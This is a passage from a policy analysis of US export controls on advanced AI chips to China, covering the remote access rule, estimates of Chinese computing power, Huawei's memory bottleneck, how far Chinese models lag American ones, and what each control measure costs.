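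Some critics in the United States objected to how the government made the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury and the National Security Council may have written it because they thought BIS would not act. But BIS now has to interpret a text it did not write, including what counts as a link between data centres or as exclusive use for recommendations.

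BIS also did not say how much computing Chinese companies were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell what share of the rentals exceeds the threshold, or whether BIS should have set it at 6 million or 24 million TPP instead.

BIS can still revise the rule. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The comment period ends less than a month before existing operators need their licences, so they may have to apply before BIS responds on those issues.

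## Whether less computing slows Chinese AI developers, and what the controls cost

Licensing reform, chip tracking and the remote access rule are justified only if denying chips to Chinese companies makes a difference. Supporters argue that fewer chips leave Chinese developers with less computing power, that less computing power gives them weaker models or the same models later, and that weaker models do less for China's military and economy. Each of these claims has less evidence behind it than the one before.

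### How much computing Chinese companies have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so it is closer to what China would have if nobody got around the controls.

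ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything.

| Source of computing | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

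The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk uses as its worldwide figure. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models need, was also about 2.8 million. The rental figure is still very uncertain because it includes a guess at undiscovered contracts.

Smuggling and rental make up just over half of the median total. Tracking and the remote access rule target these two sources, so they could have a large effect if they worked. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, projects that the United States will have about six times as much computing as Chinese firms in 2027. That would rise to 12 times if Washington stopped smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdrew the H200 licences.

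### Why Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's chips, or less than 4% as much.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, which suits fewer tasks. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents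 in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

Processors are less of a problem than memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast because Huawei also needs enough fast memory to turn those processors into competitive AI chips.

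TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) predicts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. American law and Chinese regulators have largely closed that market to Nvidia, so a high domestic share doesn't mean that buyers get enough chips. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) estimates Chinese supply at 3.5 million AI chips in 2026 and demand at more than 5 million. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered over two million of a coming Nvidia workstation chip to help make up the difference.

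The shortage may ease by the end of the decade. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. By comparison, Nvidia could make about 100 million in 2028.

### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually measure a Chinese model's lag by finding when an American model first did equally well. The result depends on the tests they use. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, runs its own tests, some of them secret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a commercial index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only hacking and related skills.

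| Comparison with the best public American or closed models | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

A lag in months does not show how different two models are in use. CAISI gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

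p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and rescales them so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

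Developers can make a model look closer to the frontier by choosing which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 about two months behind. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. A small percentage gap can still hide a large difference on hard tasks if both models can answer most of the questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading picture of how the gap has changed.

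Kimi's short lag could mean that Chinese developers are catching up, or that Kimi does better on Raschka's index than it would on CAISI's secret tests. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The true gap between the best American and Chinese models could therefore be longer or shorter than any of these figures.

### Separating the controls from everything else

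Even a precise measurement of the lag would not show that the controls caused it. Epoch AI's average starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't be compared with the lag before them. The early controls were also weak. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the H100, until October 2023.

Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by renting or smuggling them, or by training on the answers of American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies were clamping down on such tactics in November 2026, just as the government restricted rentals. Developers can also get more from the chips they have. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times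 fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. Chinese developers could therefore be only a short way behind American ones even if the controls are hurting them.

Chinese companies could also lag far behind for a long time even if the controls did very little, because they have less money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that they will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 and estimates China's build-out at only 15% to 20% of the American level. The chip shortage may hold down that spending by leaving companies with fewer chips to buy, but some of the difference would probably remain without any controls.

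Access to chips does not guarantee a leading model either. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, but on 3 December its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

Statements from Chinese developers are better evidence, because they link chip shortages to particular projects. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that in November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the new restrictions "unfortunate" and said the company's next model would take longer to train. Moonshot expects longer gaps between its releases if it loses its foreign computing. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

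Together, these accounts make it likely that the controls slow some developers, but they do not show by how many months. Executives may blame the controls for delays that have other causes. However, Tencent had little to gain from telling investors that its next model would be late, and DeepSeek's difficulty is what one would expect if Chinese chips were a poor substitute.

The November 2026 rule offers a chance to find out. Researchers could compare companies that relied heavily on foreign rentals with companies that did not:

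effect = (change in renters' lag) − (change in other companies' lag)

If the renters' average lag grows from four months to nine, while the others' grows from five to seven, the estimated effect is 5 − 2 = 3 months. Subtracting the others' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as faster progress in the United States.

A fair comparison would require researchers to choose the companies before seeing the results and test all the models on the same unpublished tasks. They would also need to know each company's budget, its total computing and how much it had copied from American models, which companies rarely disclose. Even then, the comparison would understate the rule's effect, because companies that lost their rentals would compete with the other group for Huawei's chips and slow it down too.

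### From weaker models to less power

The last step in the chain has the least evidence. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because researchers can test the relevant skills directly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' testing institutes, found the Chinese model significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. If China's military relied on Chinese models, it would get comparable hacking tools some months after American companies had them.

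Many other military uses, such as finding vehicles in satellite images, need far less computing than a frontier model. China's armed forces can also download American open-weight models. Since Ergo's release on 1 December, they have had access to a model about six months behind the frontier, even if the controls slow Chinese developers.

The economic effect is easier to see, because a company with too few chips cannot serve every customer, however good its model is. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to return to its previous pace in 2028.

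How much a delay of a few months matters depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over the effects of AI that helps build the next generation of AI. If such systems soon improve themselves without human help, the first country to get there might gain a decisive lead, but if the effects are gradual, the follower has time to catch up. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI, not semiconductors. It notes that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that the number could rise to millions by 2030, in which case a shortage would hurt more each year.

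### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), a CSIS report published in September, argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining narrow restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. On this view, a delay is valuable only if the United States uses the time to move ahead.

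Critics also argue that the controls will stop working sooner because they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* describes a precedent from the early 2000s, when the Commerce Department's attempt to keep China "two generations behind" in computer processors helped push China to try harder to build its own. Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, cites a February 2026 analysis that found China's makers of chip manufacturing equipment had reached a maturity that seemed implausible a few years earlier.

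The same may now be happening in software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading AI developers use them every day and report problems. Epoch AI thinks the controls could create a similar cycle for Huawei by pushing Chinese developers onto its chips, though that cycle has barely begun. In one sign of closer cooperation, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had a new model from the Chinese company SenseTime running on the day it was released in November, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with reason to stress such successes, and SenseTime's model was small.

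Rhodium Group has projected the ratio of American to Chinese computing power under two policies, each with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chipmaking.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak expansion | 2030, strong expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If China expands its chipmaking at the same pace under either policy, strict enforcement always leaves the United States further ahead. But if strict enforcement turns a weak Chinese expansion into a strong one, it would give the United States a bigger lead in 2027 but not by 2030, when the ratio would be 5 under either policy.

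Supporters reply that China wants to replace American chips whatever Washington does. The evidence supports this. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then limited imports of the H200, even though buying more of both would have been the quickest way to get computing. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, found that many Chinese commentators consider imported chips useful but fear a dependence that Washington could exploit at any time. Emily Harding of CSIS says some American policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips would hold back Chinese industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026).

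They also argue that China is starting from too far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still projects that Huawei will fall from 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027. This is evidence against the claim that China will soon catch Nvidia, but it doesn't show whether China would be even further behind without the controls. Rhodium Group's figures suggest that the size of the American lead in 2030 could depend on the answer.

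### Bessent and the older chips

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had pushed for stricter treatment of Megaspeed, does not want to restrict older chips further. On 20 November he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Critics can object that older chips still matter in China. The roughly 880,000 H200-class chips that BIS has approved for Chinese companies would provide about as much computing as Huawei's entire output for 2026. They also have the fast memory that Huawei lacks. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that Huawei does not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

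The disagreement has little practical effect for now. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals. If shipments resumed on the approved scale, they could replace much of the computing that the remote access rule takes away, and Bessent's two positions would work against each other. Scissors and Wong (2026) take the opposite view to Bessent's in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, arguing that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

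### What each measure costs

Some of the drawbacks that critics mention come from restricting chip sales, and the United States would face them even if it never tracked chips or regulated their rental.

| Measure | Main cost | Who bears most of it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling chips | Lost sales, slow licences | Nvidia, AMD and other exporters | Tens of billions of dollars at most, before replacement sales |
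| Tracking | Servers, software, audits | Chip designers and owners | Up to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers, plus audits |
| Remote access rule | Lost rentals, ownership checks, licences | Data centres in Asia and Europe | Up to about $26 billion a year, before replacement customers |

The sales figure comes from licence applications. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved about a quarter of them. If each chip sold for about $30,000, the remaining 2.5 million would have brought in roughly $75 billion. But the Chinese government has kept out most of the chips BIS approved, so it would probably have blocked many of the others.

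While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can also make chips for other customers with much of the factory capacity it would have used for China. IFP notes that Huang expected to sell at least $1 trillion of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips by the end of 2027 and said supply would still fall short of demand. The controls would cause Nvidia a real loss if demand fell, or if Chinese developers got so used to Huawei's software that they never came back.

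Slow licensing has also delayed sales to allies, a cost that has little to do with China's AI industry. In *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, Khalid describes a survey by the US-China Business Council, whose members trade with China. Of the many members that had waited a long time for licences, 82% said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. The survey is weak evidence about AI chips because it covered many kinds of goods and the council's members want faster licences. Hiring more licensing officers would reduce the cost of delays without loosening any control.

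Tracking is cheap by comparison. A network of timing servers that cost $12.5 million a year and covered a million chips would add $12.50 a year to the cost of owning each chip, which is worth tens of thousands of dollars. Inspections would cost more, and nobody can yet say how many Commerce would require. Any loss of trust among foreign customers is harder to estimate in dollars.

For the remote access rule, ChinaTalk's median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents gives a rough upper figure. That is equal to some 410,000 Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100s each. At the B300's late-November price of $7.19 an hour, a year's rental would come to:

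410,000 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $26 billion

The actual loss should be much smaller, because many of the rented chips are older, rentals below the threshold can continue and data centres can look for other customers. A large American cloud company can easily replace a Chinese customer, but a new data centre in Johor that planned its business around one may not survive losing it.

The remote access rule is the measure most likely to strain relations with partner countries, because Malaysia and its neighbours must accept American supervision of their data centres and lose some Chinese customers without getting any new access to chips in return. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises Washington for assuming that governments will readily give up sovereignty for American technology. These governments have few alternatives to American chips while China cannot make enough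 AI chips for its own companies. If Chinese production grows as fast as optimists expect, Huawei could have chips to spare for Malaysia by about 2030, and threats to withhold American chips would then be less effective.
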